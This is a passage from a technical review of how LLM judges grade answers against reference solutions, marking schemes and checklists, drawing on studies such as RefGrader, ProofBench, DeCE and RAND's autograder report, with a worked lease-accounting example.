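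Chain of thought also gave slightly steadier scores across languages on summaries, where the scores varied by 2.1% of their average, compared with 3.1% for the plain prompt. The overall figures were further apart, at 3.6% and 13.5%, but they are not directly comparable because the researchers did not use chain of thought for translation, the task with the most variation between languages. Chain-of-thought scores did not consistently agree best with human ratings. The highest average correlation came from a prompt that gave the judge an expert role.

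According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard items, consistency dropped sharply for weaker models such as Qwen3-30B but stayed about the same or improved for the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the correct pass-or-fail grades rose from 0.72 at minimal reasoning effort to 0.84 at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement stayed at 0.84 when it used about four times as much reasoning as at its default setting. The default already included roughly 2,400 tokens of reasoning per proof, which may be why more did not help.

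### Judges that reason by default

Researchers could once compare a judge with and without reasoning by changing only the prompt, but current models often write out their reasoning without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that giving such models a chain-of-thought instruction may interfere with their own way of working, although the paper studies problem solving, not judging.

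Switching reasoning off can be difficult too. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ordinary questions. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on such questions, averaged over five models, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

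Models complied more often when they had to choose from listed options or answer yes or no. A judge that returns "A" or "B" makes a similar choice, so direct verdicts may be easier to obtain than these figures indicate. Researchers who compare direct and reasoned judging still need to check what the judge wrote, because the setting alone does not guarantee a direct verdict.

For many current judges, the practical choice is how much reasoning to allow. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges of computer-using agents, GPT-5.6 models generally did better with more reasoning effort. But they sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little, and as effort increased, two of them generally became worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible.

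Training can also shape what a judge reasons about. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models as judges by rewarding them for correct verdicts, including for choosing the right answer in both orders of the candidates. The models learned to write out criteria, produce their own reference answers and recheck the candidates. The larger model scored 60.0% on JudgeBench, against 48.6% for the Llama model it started from.

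These habits supply much of what the sparsest prompt in the experiment by Yamauchi and colleagues left out, which makes missing specification a more plausible explanation. But two judges can write different criteria for the same question, and when a judge cannot solve the question, the reference it writes is much less useful than a checked one.

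## Comparing the answer with the reference step by step

The full procedure for step-by-step comparison has five parts:

1. Split the reference into steps, each with a result that the judge can check.
2. For each step, find the part of the candidate answer that does the same job.
3. Mark the step as equivalent if the candidate reaches the same result, missing if nothing corresponds to it, or contradictory if the candidate's result conflicts with it.
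4. Trace which later results depend on each missing or contradictory step.
5. Give a verdict, using a stated rule for how much each mismatch counts.

A person or a model can list the steps in the reference once per question, so that every judge works from the same list. Judges can still disagree about what counts as a match between the answer and a listed step.

Many reference-guided prompts are less specific than this. Krumdick and colleagues used a pointwise prompt that describes the reference as always correct and tells the judge to first compare the answer with it and identify any mistakes, but doesn't divide the comparison into parts. The large gains they measured therefore came from a correct reference and a loosely specified comparison.

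### A lease question worked through

One of their business questions suits the full procedure. Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on March 31, 2024 and $9,000 on March 31, 2025. The task is to work out how the lease affects her financial statements for the year ending December 31, 2023, under the accounting standard IFRS 16. Telephones count as low-value assets, so the standard lets her spread the payments evenly over the lease.

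The reference solution amounts to four steps:

- Total rentals: 3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000 = $21,000
- Expense per year: 21,000 / 2 = $10,500
- Expense for the nine months from April to December: 10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875
- Expense still to accrue (to record before paying it): 7,875 − 3,000 = $4,875

Suppose candidate A writes that the rentals total $21,000 over two years, or $10,500 a year, so Abigail, who has paid $3,000, must accrue another $7,500. Candidate B writes that $21,000 over 24 months is $875 a month, so nine months cost $7,875 and Abigail must accrue $4,875 on top of the $3,000 she has paid.

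| Reference step | Candidate A | Mark | Candidate B | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $21,000 in total | $21,000 | equivalent | $21,000 | equivalent |
| $10,500 a year | $10,500 a year | equivalent | $875 a month | equivalent |
| $7,875 for nine months | no adjustment | missing | $7,875 | equivalent |
| $4,875 to accrue | $7,500 | contradictory | $4,875 | equivalent |

Candidate A has two bad marks but contains only one mistake. It doesn't account for the lease covering only nine months of 2023, and then correctly subtracts 3,000 from the resulting wrong figure. Krumdick and colleagues told their human annotators to mark a whole response wrong if any part of it was wrong, which makes this answer incorrect, but a grader that awards partial credit needs a different rule.

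Candidate B is correct, although it never states the figure $10,500. A judge that searches for that number will mark the second step as missing and may reject the answer. Matching by form even favors candidate A on this step, because A states the expected number before misusing it. The judge has to match by result, treating $875 a month and $10,500 a year as the same rate.

The published reference could itself mislead a judge that matches by form. The yearly expense appears as "$3,000 + $9,000 + $9,000 / 2 years", without parentheses. Read literally, that equals $16,500, but the stated result of $10,500 is correct.

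Software can handle the simplest cases. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent mathematics competitions, converts final answers into symbolic expressions and checks whether they are equivalent to the reference, so 21/2 would match 10.5. It also uses an LLM judge to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. Neither check covers the intermediate steps, where a grader has to recognize that a monthly rate can be used in place of a yearly one.

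A prompt for the lease question could read:

> The reference solution has four results: total rentals of $21,000, an expense of $10,500 a year, an expense of $7,875 for April to December 2023, and an accrual of $4,875 after the $3,000 paid. For each result in order, quote the part of the answer that reaches it, by any method, and mark the result "equivalent", "missing" or "contradictory". If it is missing or contradictory, list the later results that depend on it. Then look for false claims that have no counterpart in the reference. Return "incorrect" if the answer contains any error, and "correct" otherwise.

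Asking the judge to quote the answer makes it harder for the judge to credit something the candidate never wrote. The judge also needs to search for extra false claims, because if it only works through the reference, it will not look at anything the candidate added.

### Aligning steps of different sizes

A candidate answer often divides the work into different steps than the reference does. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) provides rules for matching steps in such cases. The rules were developed to label data for training process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. A common way to get such labels is to have a model complete the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. This takes a lot of computation and doesn't use the reference's intermediate steps.

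In SPARE, a model labels all of a candidate's steps in one pass. For each step, it identifies the relevant parts of the question, the reference and the candidate's other steps. It then explains its judgment, names the type of error if there is one, and labels the step right or wrong. The prompt describes general signs that two steps are related, such as shared quantities or variables, and includes five worked examples.

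The lease question can illustrate the main kinds of alignment:

| Alignment | Example |
|---|---|
| One candidate step matches one reference step | Both subtract $3,000 from $7,875 |
| One candidate step covers several reference steps | The candidate writes 21,000 × 9/24 = 7,875 and never states a yearly expense |
| One reference step covers several candidate steps | The published reference adds the rentals and divides by two in one line, while the candidate uses two lines |
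| A candidate step follows from the question or from another of the candidate's steps | The candidate notes that two years are 24 months |
| A candidate step matches nothing | The candidate adds a remark about tax |

The second row shows why a "missing" mark need not count against an answer. The candidate skipped a figure given in the reference, but its result could not be right unless it had handled that part correctly.

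SPARE goes through the candidate's steps, while the lease prompt starts from the reference's. Going through the candidate's steps exposes false additions, but an omitted step gets no label of its own, so candidate A's mistake would show up only in the figures that follow from it. Going through the reference's steps exposes the omission directly but can miss a false addition, so a thorough comparison goes through both.

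The evidence that SPARE's labels help is indirect, and the gains are small. Rizvi and colleagues trained reward models on the labels, used these models to choose among 20 solutions to each problem, and compared the results with those of reward models trained only on whether the final answer was right. With each kind of reward model in its best setup, SPARE led by 0.5 percentage points on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), 0.3 on MATH (high-school competition problems), 0.1 on a question-answering dataset and 2.0 on a spatial reasoning dataset. SPARE has a clearer advantage in token efficiency. It performed about as well as methods that complete each solution many times, and was 2.3 times as efficient. The researchers tested it only with clean references and left noisy ones for later work.

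### Errors that carry forward

Tracing an error separates candidate A's one mistake from its consequence, but the prompt still has to specify whether to deduct points for the consequence. In an arithmetic exam, many teachers would deduct points for the forgotten nine months and give credit for the subtraction. In a proof, later steps may be worthless once an early one fails. When Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in Olympiad proofs, a gap in a fundamental step typically lowered the scores on other criteria too.

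*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) shows how much the partial-credit policy matters. Recent models, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded answers to seven discrete mathematics questions under a baseline prompt and under one that gave partial credit more liberally. The liberal prompt brought scores closer to the instructor's for every model family. The researchers had added it because the baseline was too strict, so the result supports matching the instructor's policy rather than grading leniently in general.

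Even so, a baseline run had the highest correlation with the instructor's total scores, which is another reason not to rate a judge by correlation alone.

### Prescribed structure compared with free reasoning

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) compares free and structured reasoning most directly, using two sets of competition mathematics solutions with human grades. Free chain of thought often made judges less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades. When the prompt structured the reasoning, agreement recovered and was often better than with no reasoning.

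This pattern was strongest for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Instructions about what to check can still give these models guidance they lack, even though they reason without being told to.

The most consistent of the strategies was comparative prompting, in which the judge explicitly compares the student's solution with the reference answer in a single pass. It ranked in the top three for correlation with human grades on all five judge models, and first on three of them. Three popular multi-step methods consistently did worse than simpler strategies:

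- G-Eval, in which the model writes its own evaluation steps before scoring.
- Chain-of-Verification, in which the model asks and answers questions to check its first draft.
- Debate, in which several copies of a model argue about the verdict.

These results make comparative prompting a good default, but they are weaker evidence for dividing the comparison into steps, because a judge can compare two solutions explicitly without going through them part by part. If the competing strategies did not include the reference, some of the lead comes from having the reference rather than from the comparison. The ranking is based on correlation, so it does not show whether the scores were too high or too low.

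Some multi-step methods do help. Ospanov and colleagues divided the grading task by possible grade rather than by proof step. They had a model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair these justifications were. The system gave more ratings to the grades that looked most promising or that it had tested least. This raised quadratic weighted kappa by 26.4% and reduced grading error by 14% compared with the best earlier grader they tested.

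### Choosing a strategy for each problem

A follow-up, *Mixture of Graders*, tested 13 strategies on 1,000 solutions to 500 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and on a second set of Olympiad solutions. Comparative prompting was again the best single strategy on average, but in 76% of cases a different strategy was best for the problem.

Hindsight inflates the 76% figure, so it does not by itself show that different problems need different strategies. If all 13 strategies were equally good and luck decided the winner on each problem, the winner would differ from any chosen default in 12 of 13 cases, or 92%.

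The better evidence is that a model could predict which strategy to use. The researchers trained a small language model on human grades to pick a strategy using only the problem and the reference, not the student's solution. On the Putnam problems, it beat the best fixed strategy for every open-weight judge. The largest reduction in mean squared error was 27.8%, or about 15% in root mean squared error, which is measured in points. The small model also worked when the solutions came from a different model than in training.

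Training such a selector requires many human-graded solutions. Without them, a project has to use one strategy for everything, and comparative prompting is the natural candidate.

### RefGrader's five stages

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, built a more elaborate version of the procedure for Olympiad proofs. A proof can take several valid routes, so their system starts from a large set of reference solutions, which they collected from the Art of Problem Solving forum. It then works in five stages:

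1. A model identifies the two to five main steps in each forum solution, groups solutions that have the same main steps in the same order, and keeps one clear example from each group.
2. The model extracts the candidate's main steps and picks the reference that shares the longest run of opening steps with it. If there is a tie, it counts how many steps the two have in the same relative order.
3. It breaks that reference down into main steps, the ideas that unlock the problem, and the smaller steps that carry them out.
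4. It divides seven points among the main steps and sets deductions for missing or faulty smaller steps.
5. It checks the candidate for errors and contradictions with the reference, then awards points.

The first, third and fourth stages do not depend on the candidate answer, so the system can save their results and run only matching and grading for each new answer.

The grading prompt also sets the order of the judge's work. The judge first assumes that every small step is correct and checks whether the main steps would then solve the problem. Next, it checks the small steps for seven types of error, such as circular reasoning or generalizing from a few examples. It lists the key facts in the reference and flags anything in the candidate answer that contradicts them. For each error, it traces the chain of later claims that depend on it and notes whether the final result still holds. For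 candidate A's lease answer, the chain would run from the unadjusted expense to the wrong accrual and end in an invalid result.

Different routes are acceptable under conditions. An alternative step must provide an equivalent insight and must not contradict the reference. If the candidate leaves it incomplete, it earns nothing, even if the idea is right. This is strict, and it could penalize an unusual proof more heavily than an incomplete version of the expected one. (Adapting the reference to an unusual answer is another way to deal with such proofs.)

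### What the steps and the points contribute

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the workflow with and without some of its stages, always with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. The first test set, from MathArena, contained model-written solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its US counterpart. Human judges had graded these from 0 to 7, and the researchers removed most of the many solutions that scored 0. The second set contained 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to problems from the IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the contest's problems are chosen. People had graded these on four levels, which the researchers converted to 1, 3, 5 and 7 points.

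The table shows mean absolute error in points, where lower is better, and quadratic weighted kappa, where higher is better.

| Version | MathArena: error | MathArena: kappa | Shortlist: error | Shortlist: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Matched reference only | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| All five stages | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| All five, more points for harder steps | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
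| All five, points for milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| All five, harder steps and milestones | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The first two MathArena errors are very large. For comparison, giving every solution the average score would have produced an error of about 1.87. The grader without a reference recognized complete proofs well, but it almost never gave fewer than 3 points, so failed attempts scored far too high. A matched reference only partly corrected this. The later stages mainly improve the grading of incomplete work, so someone who only needs to know whether a proof is complete may not need them.

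The large improvement came with the full workflow, but that version changed three things at once. It added the step analysis and the points, and it replaced a general grading prompt with the detailed one described above. None of the versions compared steps without assigning points to them. The changes in error can therefore be credited only as follows:

| Change | Fall in error, MathArena | Fall in error, Shortlist | What gets the credit |
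|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a matched reference | 0.05 | 0.18 | The matched reference |
| Adding the remaining stages | 0.78 | 0.32 | Steps, points and grading prompt together |
| Giving points for milestones | 0.23 | 0.06 | How the points are assigned |

Some evidence suggests that points account for much of the middle row. On MathArena, adding the remaining stages reduced the error by a third but raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.71 to 0.73. The judge already ranked the solutions in roughly the right order, and the added stages mainly changed the level of its scores. Points could well have this effect. On a general scale where 3 means "partial progress", a judge can easily give a hopeless attempt a 3. If a marking scheme lists the results that earn points and the attempt reaches none of them, the score should be 0.

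A judge that uses points also has an advantage when it is compared with MathArena's human grades. MathArena's expert graders wrote a scheme for each problem that rewarded partial progress, and two human judges graded each solution. An LLM judge with a similar scheme may come closer to their scores partly because it follows the same convention. The Shortlist graders used general descriptions of four levels, and the gain from the remaining stages was less than half as large on that set. Some gain remained, so a shared convention is probably not the whole explanation. But the two sets also differ in other ways, including their problems and grading scales.

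The last row of the table is the cleanest comparison, because the milestone version changed only the stage that designs the points. It rewards intermediate results that a solution can reach by different methods, rather than the reference's own steps. For instance, it gives points for establishing a lower bound without requiring a particular inequality. The same principle applies when a judge accepts $875 a month in place of $10,500 a year. The version that gives more points to harder steps also did well, but it changed the step analysis as well as the points. Combining the two ideas worked worse than either alone. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the ideas conflict because difficulty belongs to a step in one particular solution, while a milestone isn't tied to one solution.

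Extra computation does not seem to explain the gains. Running the grader several times and averaging its scores brought no consistent improvement, except in the version that gave more points to harder steps. Averaging the scores of four versions did reduce the error on the Shortlist problems, to 1.11. For comparison, the two experts who graded a different set of proofs in the study by Ospanov and colleagues differed by an average of 0.62 points on the same scale.

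A direct test of the steps would keep the step analysis and the detailed grading prompt but remove the points, so the judge uses the general scale. A second version could keep the points but use the simple prompt.

### When more structure does not help

Once a judge has a detailed marking scheme, the reference may add little. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) needed a cheap grader for training a small model to write proofs. They tested three configurations of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models with a marking scheme alone, then with a reference proof as well. The reference slightly increased the error in all three (1.19 to 1.26, 1.17 to 1.19 and 1.16 to 1.24), probably because the scheme already listed the results that mattered.

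These differences are small, and the grades that Qu and colleagues treated as correct came from Gemini 3 Pro, not from people. Gemini used a prompt adapted from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, the paper that introduced ProofBench. Qu and colleagues' measure also compares each solution's score with the average for its problem, so it doesn't detect leniency that affects all solutions to a problem equally.

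In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a reference did help. The researchers tested four prompts with OpenAI's o3-mini, all of which included a grading rubric, including one that added a graded example. They chose the prompt that added the instructor's solution because its grades were closest overall to the human graders' grades. A course rubric may leave out much of the working that a detailed marking scheme spells out, so a reference would add more.

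Breaking the judging criteria into parts can also make grading worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the US research organization RAND, compared grading methods for open-ended tasks. Using one rubric as a whole reduced error the most and the most reliably, by between 9 and 25 percentage points on a normalized scale. Splitting up the criteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches. According to RAND, presenting the criteria as a list of items may help small models or tasks with many criteria, but it has no consistent advantage.

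RAND split criteria rather than the steps of a reference solution, so its result does not directly contradict RefGrader's. RefGrader also keeps all the steps together in one grading call, which matters when steps depend on each other. A judge that received only the last step of candidate A's lease answer would see $7,500 where the reference has $4,875, and could not tell whether the candidate had made a new mistake or had subtracted correctly from a figure that was already wrong.

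## Turning the reference into a marking scheme or checklist

A reference solution shows one way to earn full marks, but not how many points an unfinished attempt deserves, which lines are routine, or whether naming the right theorem without applying it earns anything. A marking scheme, written in advance for one problem, lists the steps that matter and the points each is worth, along with the faults that lose points and the remarks that earn none.

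RefGrader introduced its points alongside several other changes, so its results could not show what the points contributed. The ProofBench experiments come closer, because the researchers gave the same judges the reference alone, the marking scheme alone, and both together.

### The scheme for one Olympiad problem

Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some *k* smaller than *n*, every real polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that *P* has a nonreal root.

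The reference solution amounts to supposing that all the roots are real and deriving a contradiction. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* pairs it with this scheme:

| Step | What the candidate has to show | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | It is enough to treat the case *n* = *k* + 1 | 1 |
| Shared zero | Leaving out one root at a time gives *n* divisors of degree *k*. Each has a zero among its *n* − 2 inner coefficients, so two of them have a zero in the same position | 2 |
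| Neighboring zeros | The polynomial built from the roots that these two divisors share has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Lemma | A polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row cannot have only distinct real roots | 2, or 1 for a partial proof |

A proof that doesn't justify the reduction can earn at most 6 points, one with a flawed lemma at most 5, and one that stops after the second step at most 3. A proof loses 1 point for minor gaps, such as failing to use the fact that the roots differ. Naming theorems, checking specific examples and observing that no root is zero earn no points.

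If a candidate completes the first three steps and then writes only that Descartes' rule of signs makes this impossible, the score is 5. A judge with only the reference solution could easily give 6 or 7, because the argument follows the reference almost to the end and then cites a theorem the reference also uses. The list of remarks that earn no points also guards against the fault that Ospanov and colleagues saw in weaker graders, which gave points for naming a theorem.

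The judge still has some decisions to make. If the candidate starts to prove the lemma but doesn't finish, the scheme gives 1 point for a partial proof, for a total of 6. But it caps the total at 5 if the lemma is "flawed", so the judge has to decide whether an unfinished proof counts as partial or flawed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the problems and the official solutions. Its prompt required that at least 4 of the 7 points go to the main idea and the critical steps, and that only the largest single deduction count. If a problem has several legitimate solutions, each gets its own list of steps, and the grader uses the list that gives the highest total. Experts rated about 85% of the schemes as reasonable and of high quality, so some schemes generated this way will probably need repair.

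### Reference, scheme or both

ProofBench contains 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a solution to every problem. Five experts graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, using the marking schemes as guidance and giving credit for valid alternative routes. Of these proofs, 40% were graded by more than one expert, with agreement of at least 90%. The median score across all the proofs was 1.

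Six models then judged the same proofs. The table shows their mean absolute error in points:

| Judge | Neither aid | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
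| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

For every judge, the marking scheme alone reduced the error much more than the reference alone. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which barely benefited from the reference but cut its error by more than half with the scheme. Given both, o3 came within one point of the expert score on 76.5% of the proofs, compared with 49.5% given neither. Yamauchi and colleagues also found that criteria mattered more than a reference on general tasks.

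Without aids, most of the error came from scoring the proofs too high, by an average of 0.92 points for o3 and 2.58 for DeepSeek-R1. With both aids, o3's scores were almost exactly right on average. As in the RefGrader tests, a general scale that offered 3 or 4 points for "partial progress" may have contributed to the high scores, and some of the gain comes from using the experts' grading convention. The experts had graded with the same schemes that the judges received, and o3's errors grew when the researchers substituted other schemes.

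The researchers rank the choice of judge far above the aids, and the aids far above the wording of the instructions. The ranking of aids over wording is well supported. Placing the judge far above the aids is less convincing, because DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme (1.298) did better than o3 with no aids (1.680), even though DeepSeek-R1 was the second-worst judge without aids. A project that cannot afford the best judge can make up much of the difference with good marking schemes.

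### Flexible, strict and minimal instructions

Only o3 did better with both the reference and the marking scheme than with the scheme alone. Adding the reference appears to have hurt the other five judges, but the wording of the prompt also changed. The scheme-only prompt told the judge to follow the scheme exactly. The prompt with both called the scheme "advisory guidance" and told the judge that if an answer used a different valid method, it should match the answer's steps to equivalent steps in the scheme.

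For three judges, the researchers also tested a strict prompt and a minimal prompt with both aids. Their errors show how much the wording matters:

| Judge | Scheme only, strict | Both, strict | Both, flexible | Both, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.069 | 1.095 | 0.964 | 1.039 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.142 | 1.231 | 1.342 | 1.424 |
| o4-mini | 1.234 | 1.266 | 1.367 | 1.360 |

Comparing the first two columns comes closest to isolating the effect of the reference, since both prompts are strict. Adding the reference slightly increased the error of all three judges. So o3's best result seems to come more from the flexible wording than from the reference, and strict wording removes more than half of the reference's apparent harm to the other two judges. Qu and colleagues also found that a reference did not help graders that already had a detailed scheme. All these differences are small compared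 with the margins of error, which are ±0.12 to ±0.18 points for most of these figures.

The strongest judge did best with the flexible prompt, while Gemini and o4-mini did best with the strict one. The researchers suggest that strong models can recognize an equivalent step in an unfamiliar proof, but weaker ones give too much credit unless the prompt requires them to follow the marking scheme.

A simpler explanation may also be that the strict prompt lowers scores whether or not they were too high. Compared with the flexible prompt, it lowered all three judges' average scores by 0.30 to 0.37 points. This brought Gemini and o4-mini, which had been too generous, closer to the experts, but it made o3, which had been about right, too harsh. The strict prompt also made all three judges worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. It may therefore correct a generous judge's scores without improving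 its judgment, and a flexible prompt looks like the better choice for picking the best of several answers.

### Proofs of problems the judge could not solve

The researchers compared the scores o3 gave without aids to those it gave with both aids. The unaided scores were 1.40 points higher on average on problems where o3's own proof had earned 2 points or fewer, and 0.90 points lower where it had earned at least 5. The researchers conclude that a judge that cannot solve a problem also struggles to tell how far someone else's proof has progressed. That finding would extend the results of Krumdick and colleagues from right-or-wrong verdicts to partial credit.

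Part of the 2.3-point swing could appear even if o3 judged every problem equally badly. The other two models often fail on problems that o3 can't solve, so most proofs of those problems deserve a score near 0. A mistaken score can only be too high when the correct score is near 0, and too low when it is near 7.

On one proof of Problem B5 from the 2022 Putnam competition, the reference and the scheme lowered o3's score from 7 points to 1. Without these aids, o3 described the proof as "essentially correct", but with them it detected that a crucial inequality fails for some values. The researchers read the 20 proofs whose scores with and without the aids differed most, by at least 4 points, and found that 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error.

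o3 had also written the B5 proof itself. Even with both aids, o3, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 each had their largest average error on their own proofs, although not all of these differences were statistically significant.

### Extra passes and repeated runs

Splitting the work into two steps helped only the weaker judge, o4-mini. Each judge first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used that output to assign a score. This lowered o4-mini's error from 1.367 to 1.245 but raised o3's from 0.964 to 1.065. It also reduced o4-mini's tendency to score too high by more than half, much as the strict prompt had done. In a three-step version, each judge graded the proof, criticized its own assessment and then gave a final verdict. The criticism reduced o3's error slightly and increased o4-mini's, and the final step made almost no difference.

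Repeating the whole judgment was more useful for o3. The median of five runs had an error of 0.926, compared with an average of 0.981 for single runs. ProofGrader is the researchers' name for o3 with both aids, the flexible prompt and several runs.

They then used it to choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The chosen proofs had an average human score of 4.14, compared with 4.62 if the best proof had been chosen every time. When o3 instead labeled each proof only as correct or incorrect, the average was 2.48. Two labels cannot separate a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one, which matters a lot when few proofs are fully correct.

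### The grader for IMO-ProofBench

A scheme does not need to assign points to every step. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes a grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems (separate from ProofBench). Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the problem, the candidate's proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines for that problem. The main scale has only four ratings: correct (7 points), almost correct (6), partial (1) and incorrect (0). The judge therefore cannot give 3 or 4 points to an attempt that has made little progress, although the human experts could use any whole number.

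Across 14 public models, the grader's average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the basic half of the benchmark and 0.93 on the advanced half. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced half was 0.87. Each average covers 30 problems, so individual errors can cancel out. If the grader gives 7 points to a worthless proof and 0 to a perfect one by the same model, that model's average is the same as if both had been graded correctly. Luong and colleagues report that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and scored unconventional but correct solutions too low. They recommend using the grader as a supplement to human checking when individual grades matter.

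They also tested judges that received neither a reference nor guidelines, on 1,000 proofs divided about evenly among the four ratings. The most accurate judge, o3, chose the right rating for 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 44.3%. The lack of a reference and guidelines probably explains part of this poor performance. But comparing these percentages with the correlations does not show how much those aids helped, because the percentages are for individual proofs and the correlations are for averages.

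### Checklists for legal answers

Legal answers often contain more separate points than proofs do, so they suit a checklist. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) derives a checklist from each reference answer with a method called DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation). Lawyers had already divided the references into required information, such as the governing statute, and helpful information, such as supporting cases.

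DeCE makes two separate comparisons. For recall, a model turns the required information into a list of criteria and checks whether the candidate answer satisfies each one. For precision, it splits the candidate answer into claims and checks each against the whole reference, including the helpful part:

recall = criteria satisfied / all criteria

precision = claims supported by the reference / all claims in the answer

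One question was about the expert affidavits required in a Minnesota medical malpractice case. The criteria included the two affidavits and their deadlines, the statute that applies when an affidavit lacks detail, and a particular court decision. The candidate answer satisfied three of the four criteria, for a recall of 0.75. The reference supported four of the answer's six claims, for a precision of 0.67.

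A single score can hide whether an answer leaves things out or adds unsupported claims. On a general scale from 0 to 4, the judge gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the top score for 71.3% of its answers. DeCE showed that these answers typically covered nearly all the required information, but that the reference supported only about 42% of their claims. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since a legal question often has valid citations that the reference omits.

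For this reason, Yu and colleagues combined the two measures in a way that favors recall:

F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The Minnesota answer scores 0.73. Across 100 answers that legal experts had assessed, DeCE's combined score had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' scores. The general scale's correlation was only 0.35, although its judge also had the reference and reasoned before scoring. Both methods used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

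This comparison favors DeCE, because the experts' scores used the same division into precision and recall, and apparently the same criteria. The shared division cannot explain the whole gap, because RAGChecker, an older method that also measures the precision and recall of individual claims, reached only 0.38. RAGChecker treats all claims in the reference alike, which suggests that separating the required ones matters. But if the experts used DeCE's criteria, that also put RAGChecker at a disadvantage. Only one expert assessed each answer, so it is unclear how closely two experts would have agreed.

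Experts reviewed all 979 criteria that the model had extracted from the references. They changed 11.95%, discarded 0.7% and added another 2.0%. Overall, 45.5% of the questions needed at least one change. The experts tightened vague wording, separated requirements that the model had merged, and allowed other valid precedents. *Thomson* (2026), a later report on the same method, keeps the two-way comparison and the criteria drawn from each reference.

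Checklists, like marking schemes, can be applied strictly or flexibly. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal practice, uses a strict checklist in one task. The judge compares a model's list of questions for a legal consultation with a list of scored items and gives points only for identical or substantively identical content. The prompt tells the judge not to assess the answer's accuracy. This keeps the judge's mistaken beliefs out of the score, but an item missing from the list earns no credit.

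### One rubric or many separate judgments

RAND's finding that a single rubric works best is the strongest evidence against dividing up the criteria. But the headline reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points compares stronger judge models with weaker ones, both using a single rubric, so it does not measure the benefit of keeping the rubric whole. The comparison between methods is in the detailed results.

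RAND tested two ways of splitting. For school essays and for replies to harmful requests, a model rewrote the rubric as a set of criteria and subcriteria, with weights tuned on artificial examples. For two biology tasks, the judge assessed one item of the grading list at a time, and the software added up the results. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scale for three of the four tasks:

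| Judge | Essays: whole | Essays: split | Harmful requests: whole | Harmful requests: split | Biology questions: whole | Biology questions: item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
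| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 | 26.3 | 15.5 |

Splitting the rubric made all five judges worse on essays and much worse on harmful requests. Whether a reply carries out a harmful request is close to a yes-or-no question, so nine weighted subcriteria can easily produce a middling score when the experts gave the lowest or highest score. RAND also suspects that the method fitted its artificial examples too closely.

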